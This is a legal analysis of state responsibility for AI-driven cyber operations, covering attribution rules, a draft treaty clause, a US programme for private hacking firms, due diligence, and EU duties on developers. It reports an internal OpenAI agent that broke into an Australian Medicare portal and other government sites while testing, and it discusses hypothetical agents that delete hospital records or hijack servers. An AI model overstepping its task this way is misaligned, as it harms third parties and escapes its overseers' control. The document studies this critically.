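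The ICJ returned to effective control in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It accepted that overall control might be suitable for classifying a conflict, but thought that it stretched the link between a state and its responsibility too far. The Court did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia. It did hold that Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent genocide. (A state's duties over harm that it did not commit belong mainly to the law of due diligence, the subject of the next section.)

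Suppose B gives an organised group of patriotic hackers an agent, money for servers and a general list of enemy institutions, and the group picks the hospital and starts the attack. If B also helped to plan the campaign, it is probably responsible for the attack under *Tadić* but probably not under *Nicaragua*. The choice of test could decide similar disputes about real operations, including the 2025 espionage campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude.

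Nayak and colleagues argue that autonomy does not affect this analysis, because neither Article depends on whether a human or a machine performed the act. That is right for Article 4, but autonomy seems to matter under Article 8, because effective control concerns who directs an operation, and an autonomous agent can change the answer. If B's engineers set the agent's limits, watch its progress and can stop it remotely, B may control the attack more closely than the United States controlled the contras. If B hands over a finished agent and loses contact with it, nobody may be directing the operation while it runs, and D will struggle to show that B did. This gives supplier states a bad incentive, because keeping an off switch increases their legal exposure.

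States also buy AI models from private companies. Just Security noted that the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to use their models on classified systems. It also cited reports in June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos in offensive operations. When the NSA attacks a network with such a model, the attack is American conduct under Article 4. The NSA's purchase does not make the company's decision to train the model, or to sell it to other customers, American conduct. If the company's engineers ran part of the attack on the agency's instructions, Article 8 would attribute that part to the United States.

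Boutin mentions a proposal by other scholars to treat private suppliers of AI for government decisions as state actors. That proposal concerns US constitutional doctrine, and the Articles on State Responsibility contain no equivalent. The law described so far does not address a developer that only sells a capable model to B's cyber command.

Under Article 11, a state takes on conduct that was not originally its own if it later acknowledges and adopts that conduct. In 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to keep it going. The ICJ held in 1980 that this had turned the occupation into an act of the state. Praise alone is not enough. If B's president congratulates a gang whose agent broke into the hospital, the attack is still the gang's. But B has probably adopted the operation if it claims it as its own and keeps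 the stolen access as leverage over D.

Under Article 16, a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the helping state committed it. The Commission's commentary adds that the help must be meant to facilitate the wrongful act. Boutin gives the example of a state whose AI supplies possible targets to an ally that attacks them without proper human checks. Repeated mistakes could give the supplier the knowledge that Article 16 requires. In the opening case, A's government has not assisted a wrongful act merely because a company on its territory sold a model. Its position would be worse if it provided the model itself, or kept approving deliveries to B after D had published proof of what happened to the hospital.

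### Duties before anyone deploys the agent

Boutin argues that a state can become responsible before any attack, while it is still building or buying the system. Because Article 2 requires no damage, a state commits a wrongful act as soon as the way it develops military AI breaches an obligation.

Boutin finds several such obligations. States must ensure respect for humanitarian law, which in her view includes designing and training systems to comply with it. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. She argues that this review can cover military AI that is not itself a weapon. A state that buys a system must ask the seller how it works and test it, and "wilful blindness" is no excuse. If a system cannot be made to comply, the state must stop it or redesign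 it so that humans do more of the work.

State B's cyber command therefore cannot rely on the safety tests of the company in A and has to do its own. A red line on states might not need to create a new duty to test before deployment, because part of one already exists.

The duty to review weapons, however, binds only the Protocol's parties, and the United States is not one. Much of Boutin's argument also depends on the law of armed conflict, but most state hacking happens in peacetime. She adds human rights duties, but states disagree about how far they owe these to people abroad. Compliance is also hard to see, and Nayak and colleagues report that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. Boutin raises the possibility of strict liability, under which a state would answer for harm from a hazardous activity even if it had been careful, but she recognises that states would have to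 adopt new rules for it.

### A treaty text and its exception

Nayak and colleagues have drafted a model treaty clause, one of the few texts to state in legal language what a deploying state would owe. Under the clause, a state that authorises an autonomous cyber system is responsible for harm the system causes by acting autonomously "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", whether or not a human was involved in any targeting decision. The state is not responsible if it can show both that the system scored above a set threshold for human control when the state deployed it and that the harm came from an action "outside the system's programmed operational parameters".

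The score, which they call Meaningful Human Control or MHC, has five components, each between 0 and 1. They measure how well the state understands the system (U), can predict its targets (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit it afterwards (A):

MHC = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

The required score rises with the chance, π, that the most civilian-looking target on the system's list is civilian. It also depends on the minimum acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which the paper sets at 15. With the paper's weights, the required score is 0.7π + 0.28, or 0.98 when the target is certain to be civilian. The eleven state operations scored in the paper range from 0.19 to 0.66, with Stuxnet at 0.44. A hypothetical, very well-governed defensive system scores 0.91.

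The paper states that all these numbers are illustrative and not fitted to data. No court has adopted the ratio of 15, and the paper specifies a panel of experts to set the weights, but none was convened. As a partial check, three separate instances of a language model scored the same cases. All three placed the imaginary system between 0.80 and 0.82, below the threshold of 0.875 that applies when π is 0.85. The scores do not measure how much control states have had over their operations.

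The exception is a more serious problem than the numbers because it would narrow existing law. Under Articles 4 and 7, a state answers for its forces even when they exceed their instructions, but under the clause a state with a high enough score would not answer for an agent that exceeded its programming. Article 55 allows a special treaty rule to displace the general ones, so the clause could prevail between the parties to the treaty. The exception would let some states escape liability by pointing to the AI's autonomy, contrary to the paper's stated aim.

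Even without the exception, the main rule is narrower than Article 7, because it covers only action within the authorisation. If the authorised and programmed limits are the same, an agent that strays beyond them is already outside the rule, and the state does not need a good score to avoid responsibility under it. The exception matters only if the two sets of limits differ, for example if a commander authorised attacks on a whole region and engineers programmed the agent to attack one ministry. Article 7 may be meant to continue to apply outside the clause, but this would need to be stated in the text.

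The formula also helps states in the wrong cases. Because π depends on the targets that the state intended, an agent sent against a military network faces a low threshold. If π is 0.2, the threshold is 0.42, and even Stuxnet would pass it under the paper's scores. If the agent sent against the military network then strays into a hospital, the state can invoke the exception. An agent aimed at the hospital from the start would need 0.98, but the state couldn't invoke the exception anyway, because the attack would be within the agent's parameters.

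Another, smaller flaw is that the treaty text mentions only the total score, even though the paper recommends checking each component separately. The paper warns that a total can hide one bad component, and gives the example of a system that passes overall with an override score of only 0.60.

It would be better to remove the exception, or to let good control affect only the assurances and remedies that follow a breach, not whether a breach occurred. The rest of the clause mostly restates Article 4, but it still has some value because states may find a plain statement about autonomous systems harder to dispute than a general principle.

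Malik and colleagues address a related problem, that nobody outside the executive may know a state has authorised an agent. They propose that governments notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising one for offensive use that might affect civilian infrastructure. American law already requires written notice to Congress within 48 hours of certain sensitive military operations, such as a raid to kill or capture a particular person, but only quarterly briefings on military cyber operations. Of the six national oversight bodies they compared, at most one, the US congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive the proposed notice today, and only for operations under intelligence authority, not for those the military runs under its own. Notification would not help D directly, but it would create a record that a later inquiry could use.

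### The American programme for private firms

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that tests several of these rules together. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) directs the government's National Coordination Center to set up a programme in which vetted American companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups.

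Companies may take part in surveillance operations, in which they enter computers without the owner's permission to collect information, and in "effects" operations, in which they may disrupt or destroy data, networks and the physical equipment that networks control. They can collect information from commercial clients about threats and then propose targets, but they cannot act on their own account. Each company needs a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security, and the programme's two directors, one from each department, must review each operation and give "written approval and direction" before it begins. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

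The memorandum excludes groups that are an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under its direction, but officials are to assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A gang that usually steals for itself but sometimes attacks power stations on a ministry's orders is not wholly operated by that ministry. Under Article 8, those attacks could still be the foreign state's conduct, and that state might see an American operation against the gang as an attack on its own proxies.

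The directors also may not approve operations with "Critical Outcomes", meaning those likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. Destroying a hospital's records for a week would not necessarily qualify. The limit applies to the directors' delegated power, and the memorandum does not specify whether anyone more senior could approve an operation with Critical Outcomes.

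The firms' operations would be attributable to the United States for more than one reason. The directors are officials, so their decision to approve an operation is American conduct under Article 4. The firms act on written government instructions, which satisfies Article 8 without proof of effective control. They are in much the same position as the men who mined Nicaragua's harbours. Article 5 may also apply, because the programme is part of federal law enforcement and breaking into suspects' property is ordinarily a police power. It is unclear, however, whether a presidential memorandum and a contract "empower" the firms by law, as Article 5 requires.

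The government could hardly deny that it controls the firms, because the programme's legality under domestic law depends on that control. American law makes it a crime to enter other people's computers without authorisation but exempts lawfully authorised law enforcement and intelligence activity. The memorandum places the firms under federal "control and oversight" expressly with that statute in mind. The arrangement that is supposed to protect a company from prosecution in the United States therefore also makes its operation abroad an act of the United States.

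An operation attributed to a state can still be lawful, for example if a foreign state consents to the disruption of a gang's servers on its territory. The memorandum requires the programme to respect the United States' international obligations. Without consent, the United States would be enforcing its criminal law on foreign territory, which international law generally forbids. How that rule applies to a remote operation is part of the dispute over sovereignty.

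Suppose the directors approve an operation to wipe a ransomware gang's server in state C, and the company gives the job to an AI agent. The agent discovers that the gang keeps backups with a commercial hosting firm, logs in with a stolen password and deletes a storage system that also holds the records of the hospital in D. The memorandum requires a company that discovers it has exceeded its approved limits to stop, limit the consequences and notify the center immediately. This duty is broad enough to cover a foreign hospital, but the drafters were evidently thinking about people at home, since all their examples of such excesses concern Americans or computers in the United States.

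Stopping would not undo the deletion. If the firm falls under Article 5, Article 7 applies, and conduct that exceeded the firm's authority is still attributed to the United States. If only Article 8 applies, the Commission's commentary suggests asking whether the act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Deleting the gang's backups was incidental, and the hospital's records were deleted with them, so attribution is likely. It would be less likely if the agent had hijacked the hosting firm's computers to mine cryptocurrency for its own running costs. Even then, the act would be attributable if it took place under the state's effective control, whatever the instructions were. The memorandum calls for procedures that ensure the government's "complete oversight and control" of the companies' performance, and D's lawyers would quote it as evidence of effective control. They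 would not need to show that anyone foresaw what the agent would do.

The memorandum leaves room for AI agents, but its procedures suit them poorly. Requiring an approved plan to list every action would effectively exclude autonomous agents. If the plan can name a target and leave the method open, agents are allowed, but officials approve an operation without knowing its details. A company must also warn the center if it comes to believe that an approved operation may have Critical Outcomes. An agent working overnight could create that risk before any employee is aware of it.

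Just Security's analyst suggested safeguards for this situation, including testing agents on realistic simulated networks, monitoring them in real time, giving operators the means to shut them down, and keeping logs that nobody can alter. The analyst also wanted a narrower list of targets, and reports to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits. Under the law of state responsibility, the United States would still be responsible for a wrongful act with these safeguards in place, but they would make such an act less likely and easier to reconstruct.

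The two directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to write the operating procedures, which could have settled whether AI agents are allowed. The government does not appear to have published any. Ten days after the deadline, *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026) still described the center as recently directed to build the programme. The procedures may exist in secret, since parts of them must follow a classified annex.

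It is also uncertain how many companies will join. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the memorandum lacked details that would decide whether the effort succeeds. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubted that executives at companies large enough to matter would accept such ill-defined legal and operational risks. Their caution is understandable, because American responsibility towards D does not by itself protect a company or its staff from D's courts.

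China may face similar questions. It revised its National Defense Mobilization Law, which concerns the use of civilian resources and personnel, sixteen days after the American memorandum, according to Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*. If Beijing used that law to call up a company's engineers to run cyber agents, Articles 5 and 8 would apply to them as they do to American contractors.

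## What a state owes others for AI built by private companies

In the opening case, state A's government neither attacked the hospital in D nor helped anyone to do so. A private company trained the model and sold it to B's cyber command, and the company's conduct is not A's. D may still have a complaint against A for a lack of due diligence if A took too little care over what its companies might do to other states. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, describe due diligence as a standard of conduct that requires a state to make its best efforts to prevent, stop and redress harm. A state that makes those efforts has complied even if the harm still happens. Failing to make them is the state's own wrong, so D does not need the rules on attribution.

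If this duty already requires state A to control its AI companies, a red line on developers would partly repeat existing law. But the duty comes mainly from cases about fumes, mines and rivers, and governments disagree about whether it applies to computers.

### The cases behind the duty

In the 1920s and 1930s, a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia River valley into the United States, where it damaged crops and timber. The two governments went to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal set limits on the smelter's emissions. It held that a state must protect other states against "injurious acts by individuals" within its jurisdiction, at least when the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear. *Trail Smelter* is the usual starting point for claims about private companies, but it is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests.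 Canada had in effect agreed beforehand to pay for any damage the tribunal found, so the arbitrators did not need to decide whether Canada had been careless.

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the ICJ never established who had laid the mines. But in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania had not warned the ships, though it watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the mines. Since an injured state usually cannot investigate on another state's territory, the Court allowed Britain to prove Albania's knowledge by inference, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. The Court did not accept that a state knows about everything on its territory.

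The *Pulp Mills* judgment of 2010 is more informative about supervision. Argentina had sued Uruguay for authorising privately owned pulp mills on the river that forms their border. The ICJ explained that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor both public and private operators. The state must also require an environmental impact assessment if a proposed industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border. The court found that Uruguay had failed to inform and consult Argentina as their river treaty required, but that Argentina did not prove Uruguay had been careless about pollution. In 2011, international judges applied a similar standard to states that sponsor seabed mining companies.

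In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ found that states must meet a stringent standard of due diligence in preventing significant harm to the climate. It also found that a state may be responsible if it does not regulate the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction. What a state must do depends on its capabilities, current science and international standards. The opinion concerned the environment and does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but it is the Court's plainest statement that failing to regulate private business can be a wrongful act.

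If D relied on these cases against A, it would have to establish that:

- the activity took place on A's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction;
- A knew about the activity or the risk, or should have known (lawyers call the latter constructive knowledge);
- the harm, or the risk of it, was serious enough;
- A could reasonably have taken measures against it; and
- A failed to take them.

D might not have to prove that the measures would have worked. In Bosnia's genocide case the ICJ did not require that proof, although it stressed that it was ruling only on the duty to prevent genocide.

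These elements mean different things under the two general duties that Coco and de Souza Dias draw from the cases. Under the *Corfu Channel* principle, a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states, and it has to act when it learns of such a use. Under the no-harm principle, a state must prevent significant harm across its borders, even from lawful activities, so it has to act once it knows of a risk. Only the no-harm principle could have required A to act when the company released its model, because nobody was yet using A's territory against D.

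The International Law Commission set out that principle in draft articles in 2001, which require a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to minimise the risk. Harm can be "significant" without being grave, which would help D. But the articles are seriously limited because they cover only activities that risk causing harm through their physical consequences, such as a chemical leak. D could argue that deleted hospital records also qualify if patients missed treatment and died, but it would struggle to make that argument if someone had only copied the records.

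### Whether the duty binds in cyberspace

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) contains the best-known statement of a binding duty. A group of experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, but it is not an official NATO document and does not itself bind any state. Under Rule 6, a state must exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or computer infrastructure under its governmental control, to be used for cyber operations that affect the rights of other states and have "serious adverse consequences" for them. Rule 7 adds that the state must take all feasible measures to end such operations. The experts thought the duty applies even when a state did not know about an operation but should have known. They did not think it requires general preventive measures, such as monitoring every network on the state's territory.

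In the opening case, these rules apply most clearly to C, which hosts the rented computers. Whether they apply to A depends on how the company supplied the model. If B's agent sent its requests to the company's servers in A, as customers of closed models often do, part of the operation ran through A, and A would have to act once it knew. If B had downloaded an open-weight model, no part of the operation would have run through A, and A's earlier failure to regulate the release would not breach either rule.

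The United Nations version is weaker. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on norms for using information and communications technologies. Under norm 13(c), states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" that use those technologies. The experts described the norms as voluntary and non-binding.

The Netherlands announced in 2019 that it regards due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation in its own right, and France, Germany and Japan have also treated it as binding. Coco and de Souza Dias listed four sceptics in 2021: Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The same year, the United States told the UN that it had not found the evidence needed to show a general due diligence obligation under international law. This objection matters most for AI because the United States has jurisdiction over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

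Roy Schondorf, then Israel's deputy attorney general, explained the sceptics' reasoning in a speech that EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, published in December 2020. A customary rule requires widespread practice that states follow because they believe the law demands it. Schondorf acknowledged that national computer emergency teams exchange information and help one another with incidents, but they do so voluntarily, and he saw no widespread practice beyond that.

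Coco and de Souza Dias think this debate is about the wrong question. In their view, existing international law applies to computers by default, unless states have made a contrary rule, so their argument does not depend on states having agreed to a new rule called "cyber due diligence". A patchwork of older duties therefore remains in force, including the *Corfu Channel* and no-harm principles, the duty to protect human rights within a state's jurisdiction, and duties under humanitarian law during armed conflict.

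This is a good answer to the claim that cyberspace is exempt. A state that knew of an attack on a foreign hospital from its territory could hardly defend its silence on the ground that the weapon was software. But each duty in the patchwork has limits. The no-harm principle may apply only where there are physical consequences, and A's human rights duties may not extend to a patient in D. The American objection also concerns whether a general obligation exists at all, so showing that general obligations apply to computers does not fully answer it. D could make a respectable legal argument against A, but A might reject its premise.

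### An accident in a private laboratory

Suppose a company in A is testing its own model when the model gets onto the internet and deletes the hospital's records. The government of A knew the company's tests were careless.

Norm 13(c) concerns "internationally wrongful acts", which only states can commit. Nobody can attribute this accident to A or any other state, so the norm, read literally, does not cover it, regardless of the damage or what A knew.

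The literal reading also excludes ransomware gangs that work only for themselves, which governments probably did not intend. In 2021 another group of UN experts explained that a state should not permit "another State or non-State actor" to commit internationally wrongful acts from its territory. Strictly, a gang acting for itself cannot commit such an act, so the experts were either using the term loosely or thinking of groups that act for a state.

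For private hackers, the Tallinn experts asked whether the operation would have been unlawful if the host state had carried it out itself. The gang's attack meets this test, since a state that held a foreign hospital to ransom would surely be breaking some rule. The test is less helpful for the accident. If an agency of A had deleted the records by mistake, it would have coerced nobody, and whether it had violated D's sovereignty would depend on the unresolved dispute between governments such as France and Britain.

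The word "knowingly" is another obstacle. A knew that the tests were careless but did not know that this model would escape on that day. The no-harm principle would help D more, because it covers lawful activities and requires only a known risk. The *Corfu Channel* wording is also slightly wider than the norm's, because it refers to acts contrary to the rights of other states. Coco and de Souza Dias note that most but not all such acts are internationally wrongful.

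The drafters of a red line could require each state to take reasonable measures against harmful cyber operations by any company or AI system under its jurisdiction, whether or not anyone intended the operation. This would cover the laboratory accident, and leaving out the UN phrase would avoid a dispute over whether a company can commit an internationally wrongful act.

### What a government learns from testing a model

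Members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, have applied due diligence directly to AI agents. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, their article in Just Security, says international law "arguably" requires a state to exercise care when it allows companies to develop and deploy agents on its territory. On this account, the state must try to prevent or mitigate harm to other states and to companies and individuals abroad, whether an agent malfunctions or somebody misuses it. But the article warns that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harms, and an agent's actions may be unpredictable.

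How much this caveat matters depends on how precisely a state must foresee the harm. In early 2026 no official could have predicted that a model asked about medical spending would break into an Australian statistics portal. It was easier to predict that some capable model with internet access would eventually enter a system without permission. That general foresight should be enough, just as a government that licenses a fireworks factory beside its border can foresee the risk of an explosion without knowing which building will explode.

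Government testing can provide some of that foresight. Suppose CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, finds that an unreleased model can take over a company's network by itself. The United States then knows that the model has this ability. Under the no-harm principle, the result is strong evidence that the government knew of a risk. It is much weaker evidence under the *Corfu Channel* principle, because Albania knew about particular mines in a particular strait, while a test report does not identify any victim or operation. If a friendly government told Washington about the problem, for example after testing by Britain's AISI, the United States could not easily deny that it had notice.

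It also matters what the test measured, because most of the cyber evaluations described earlier measure only what a model can do when told to attack. They do not show how often it would attack without being told to, which is the main danger in a laboratory accident. Evaluators would have to measure that separately, by giving the model an ordinary task in which it meets an obstacle.

Evaluators may also receive the wrong model, or receive the right one too late. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal and ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. A government that tests models only shortly before release would learn little about what earlier versions do inside the company.

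Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, a court can ask what a reasonable government would have found out, so a government can't fully protect itself by refusing to test AI models. It would have difficulty claiming ignorance if its own companies had published warnings about their models' cyber abilities. But it might still do better in court than a government that tested a model, read the results and did nothing, which is a reason for a red line to make testing compulsory.

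### What a host state could reasonably require

The Commission's 2001 articles are a useful guide to reasonable measures, though it is doubtful that they apply to software. Under them, a state must require prior authorisation for hazardous activities, base its decision on a risk assessment, and notify states that the activity is likely to affect. For AI, this could mean a licence to develop models above a capability threshold, tests before a model gets internet access even inside the company, and prompt incident reports, which the host state passes on to whoever was affected. *Pulp Mills* adds that someone has to check whether the company complies.

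None of the cases requires a state to adopt this list. Due diligence lets each state choose its means, so the United States could argue that voluntary testing and ordinary liability law are enough. The statutes covered in the next section may gradually affect what counts as reasonable, because a measure is harder to call excessive once several countries require it. The country where a leading developer trains its models also owes more than a small state that only hosts a data centre.

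OpenAI's own reforms are evidence of what is practicable. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, testified that the company now monitored models in real time during training tests. An alarm sounds if a model interacts with the internet in a way it should not. He said this had enabled the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI was also spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for earlier incidents.

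So by October 2026, a large developer could evidently have complied with a law that required such monitoring and reporting. It could probably have done much of this in June as well, though hindsight makes the task look easier than it was. Reviewing years of old records would be unreasonably expensive for a small company, but setting an alarm on new tests should cost far less.

A state can also act through the companies that supply computing power. Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026), an abstract for a paper, notes that cloud and computing providers can identify customers, keep records, monitor certain uses and restrict access. Luo proposes that states require them to identify customers, preserve records, report defined high-risk activity and suspend access in specific cases. These duties would vary with the severity and likelihood of the harm, what the provider knows, how much it controls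 and how much influence it has over the customer. Under international law, the state owes a duty of due diligence, to the extent that it applies, and regulates the providers to fulfil it. Luo does not claim that the providers owe this duty themselves.

This proposal suits state C particularly well. C has no AI industry to license, but it can require the firm that rented out the computers to know its customers and respond to a complaint. The proposal also covers agents built on open-weight models, because their users must still rent computers unless they already own enough, as B's cyber command might.

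Requiring cloud providers to identify their customers and keep records would have done little to prevent a developer's own accident. Any provider that OpenAI used for its test would have seen a well-known customer doing its usual work, and could have met the requirement in full without preventing the intrusion.

### The Medicare portal

The Medicare incident is close to a real version of the laboratory accident. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent research Australian spending on medicines. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The article is based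 on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

OpenAI later told the agency that its model had found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, but Edison, in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, lists credentials among what it retrieved. This conflict matters because stolen credentials can open other systems, but OpenAI's email is the more direct source.

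OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing its agents' past behaviour. Stone (2026) calculated in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that the company took another 30 days to notify Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address for security tips from the public, and staff did not notice the email until the next afternoon. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

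Jurisdiction is the easiest part of a claim against the United States to establish, because an American company ran the agent and the United States could have regulated its tests.

Knowledge is much harder to prove. It is unclear when American officials learned of the breach. The timeline in Information Age mentions no American agency up to 19 September, and *Hostile acts without intent*, a Lowy Institute commentary of 25 September, found no suggestion that Washington had ordered the intrusion. If no official knew of it in June, the United States did not knowingly allow it. Australia would then have to argue that the United States should have known of the risk. But that risk became obvious to everyone only in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to newspaper reporting cited by Stone, OpenAI employees had complained months earlier that the company was not monitoring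 its tests properly. That is good evidence of the company's knowledge, but not of the government's.

Australia would have a better argument that the United States should have warned it in August. By then the United States knew that OpenAI's agents had broken out of one test, and it could have asked the company what else they had done. OpenAI had found the Medicare intrusion in its review by 11 August. The agent was no longer in the portal, but the hole it had used stayed open for another five weeks, until staff took the portal offline, and a malicious intruder could have found it. The Court likewise held Albania responsible for failing to warn of a danger, though it could not prove that Albania had created the danger.

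The comparison with *Corfu Channel* is fairly close if an American agency learned of the flaw in August and kept quiet. If OpenAI told no one, Australia would have to show that the United States had a duty to ask, which the judgment does not establish. Requiring companies to report such incidents to their own government would fill this gap. The host state would then know soon after the company did, and any failure to pass on the warning would be attributable to the state itself.

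The harm was probably not serious enough in any case. Ministers called the data "non-sensitive" and the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The Tallinn experts thought inconvenience, minor disruption or negligible expense would fall below their threshold. Investigating the breach took staff time, but when Stone asked how much, and what other work had to wait, nobody could tell him. Without such figures, Australia would find it hard to show a serious economic loss.

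It could instead argue from risk, since an agent able to run instructions on a government server might next time reach a system that people's treatment depends on. That risk is a good reason to regulate the tests. But a legal claim about the June intrusion would run into the limits of the no-harm principle, because it had no physical consequences and the portal held only statistics.

### What Australia claimed, and against whom

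Australia directed its complaints at OpenAI. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, expressed "extreme concern" to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told him the company had taken "way too long" to report the breach, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon apologised in person at the October hearing.

On 24 September the Australian government began a rapid review under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The department's *Terms of Reference* covers reporting requirements, the obligations of AI firms, whether Australian offences and penalties are adequate, and the security of government networks. It does not mention the responsibility of another state. The closest item to diplomacy is a reference to Australia's work on common global standards for reporting safety incidents.

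Possible reasons for this are that the harm was small, the United States is Australia's main ally, and OpenAI had admitted what happened. Australia's view of the law would also have made a claim awkward. Since 2017 it has maintained that a state "should" take reasonable steps to end an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to end it. An accident by a private company fits that description no better than it fits norm 13(c).

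A duty may still exist despite one government's restraint towards an ally, since states often let minor wrongs pass. But customary law develops partly through the claims states make against each other. In this case, an AI agent broke into a government's server, and the government treated the matter as one between itself and a company.

At the parliamentary inquiry's October hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, as Information Age reported. This suggests an injured state may depend entirely on the developer for its evidence. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state government websites. In September, ministers had known of the Medicare portal and three other websites, and had said the activity on those three appeared normal.

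The rapid review ended on 10 November, when the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Nobody outside the government can therefore check what the review concluded about the cause of the breach or anyone's legal responsibility. The recommendations concern companies' future duties. The government is to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and agents' cyber incidents, and to explore legal protection for companies that report promptly. Companies currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, as OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government also plans to create an AI safety regulator and to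 introduce legislation in 2027.

OpenAI is unlikely to face prosecution for the June breach. The federal police told the inquiry they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. For future cases, the review recommended exploring a "failure to prevent" offence. Bot Mutiny reported that a developer could commit this offence if its model behaved harmfully and the company had not taken "reasonable steps" to stop it.

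That wording is close to due diligence, but it puts the duty on the company instead of its host state. Australia would have to prove what OpenAI did or failed to do, but not what the US government knew. It would not need to settle whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace, or persuade an ally to accept responsibility. The offence would be easiest to enforce against companies with staff, customers or assets in Australia, such as OpenAI, which has roughly 75 employees there according to a commercial directory cited by Stone. A developer with none of these could ignore an Australian fine, and Australia would then need help from the developer's own government.

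## Laws and company rules that already bind developers

The European Union and California already require AI developers to deal with the risk of cyberattacks. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and Australia plans to legislate that year. Developers have also set limits for themselves. A red line on developers could therefore build on these laws and limits, although none of the laws forbids a company to train a model that can carry out cyberattacks on its own.

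### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, when they carry what the Act calls systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to carry this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations of computing. The developer may argue that its model does not, and the European Commission can add models that used less. Computing power is a convenient test because a company can estimate it before training, whereas a model's abilities have to be measured afterwards. But it is a rough guide to hacking skill, and a smaller model trained specifically to find software flaws might fall below the threshold.

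Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by having people try to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Farrell (2026) points out in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks. He adds that the Act applies as early as pre-training, the first large-scale stage of training a model, if the company plans to sell the model in the Union.

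A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply with the European rules. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta has refused. Signatories must always assess four risks, including "cyber offence", which the Code describes as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by automating the search for software flaws or making attacks much easier for beginners. Signatories also promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is the closest those rules come to a prohibition, but each company defines "acceptable" for itself, and the Commission can only review the definition.

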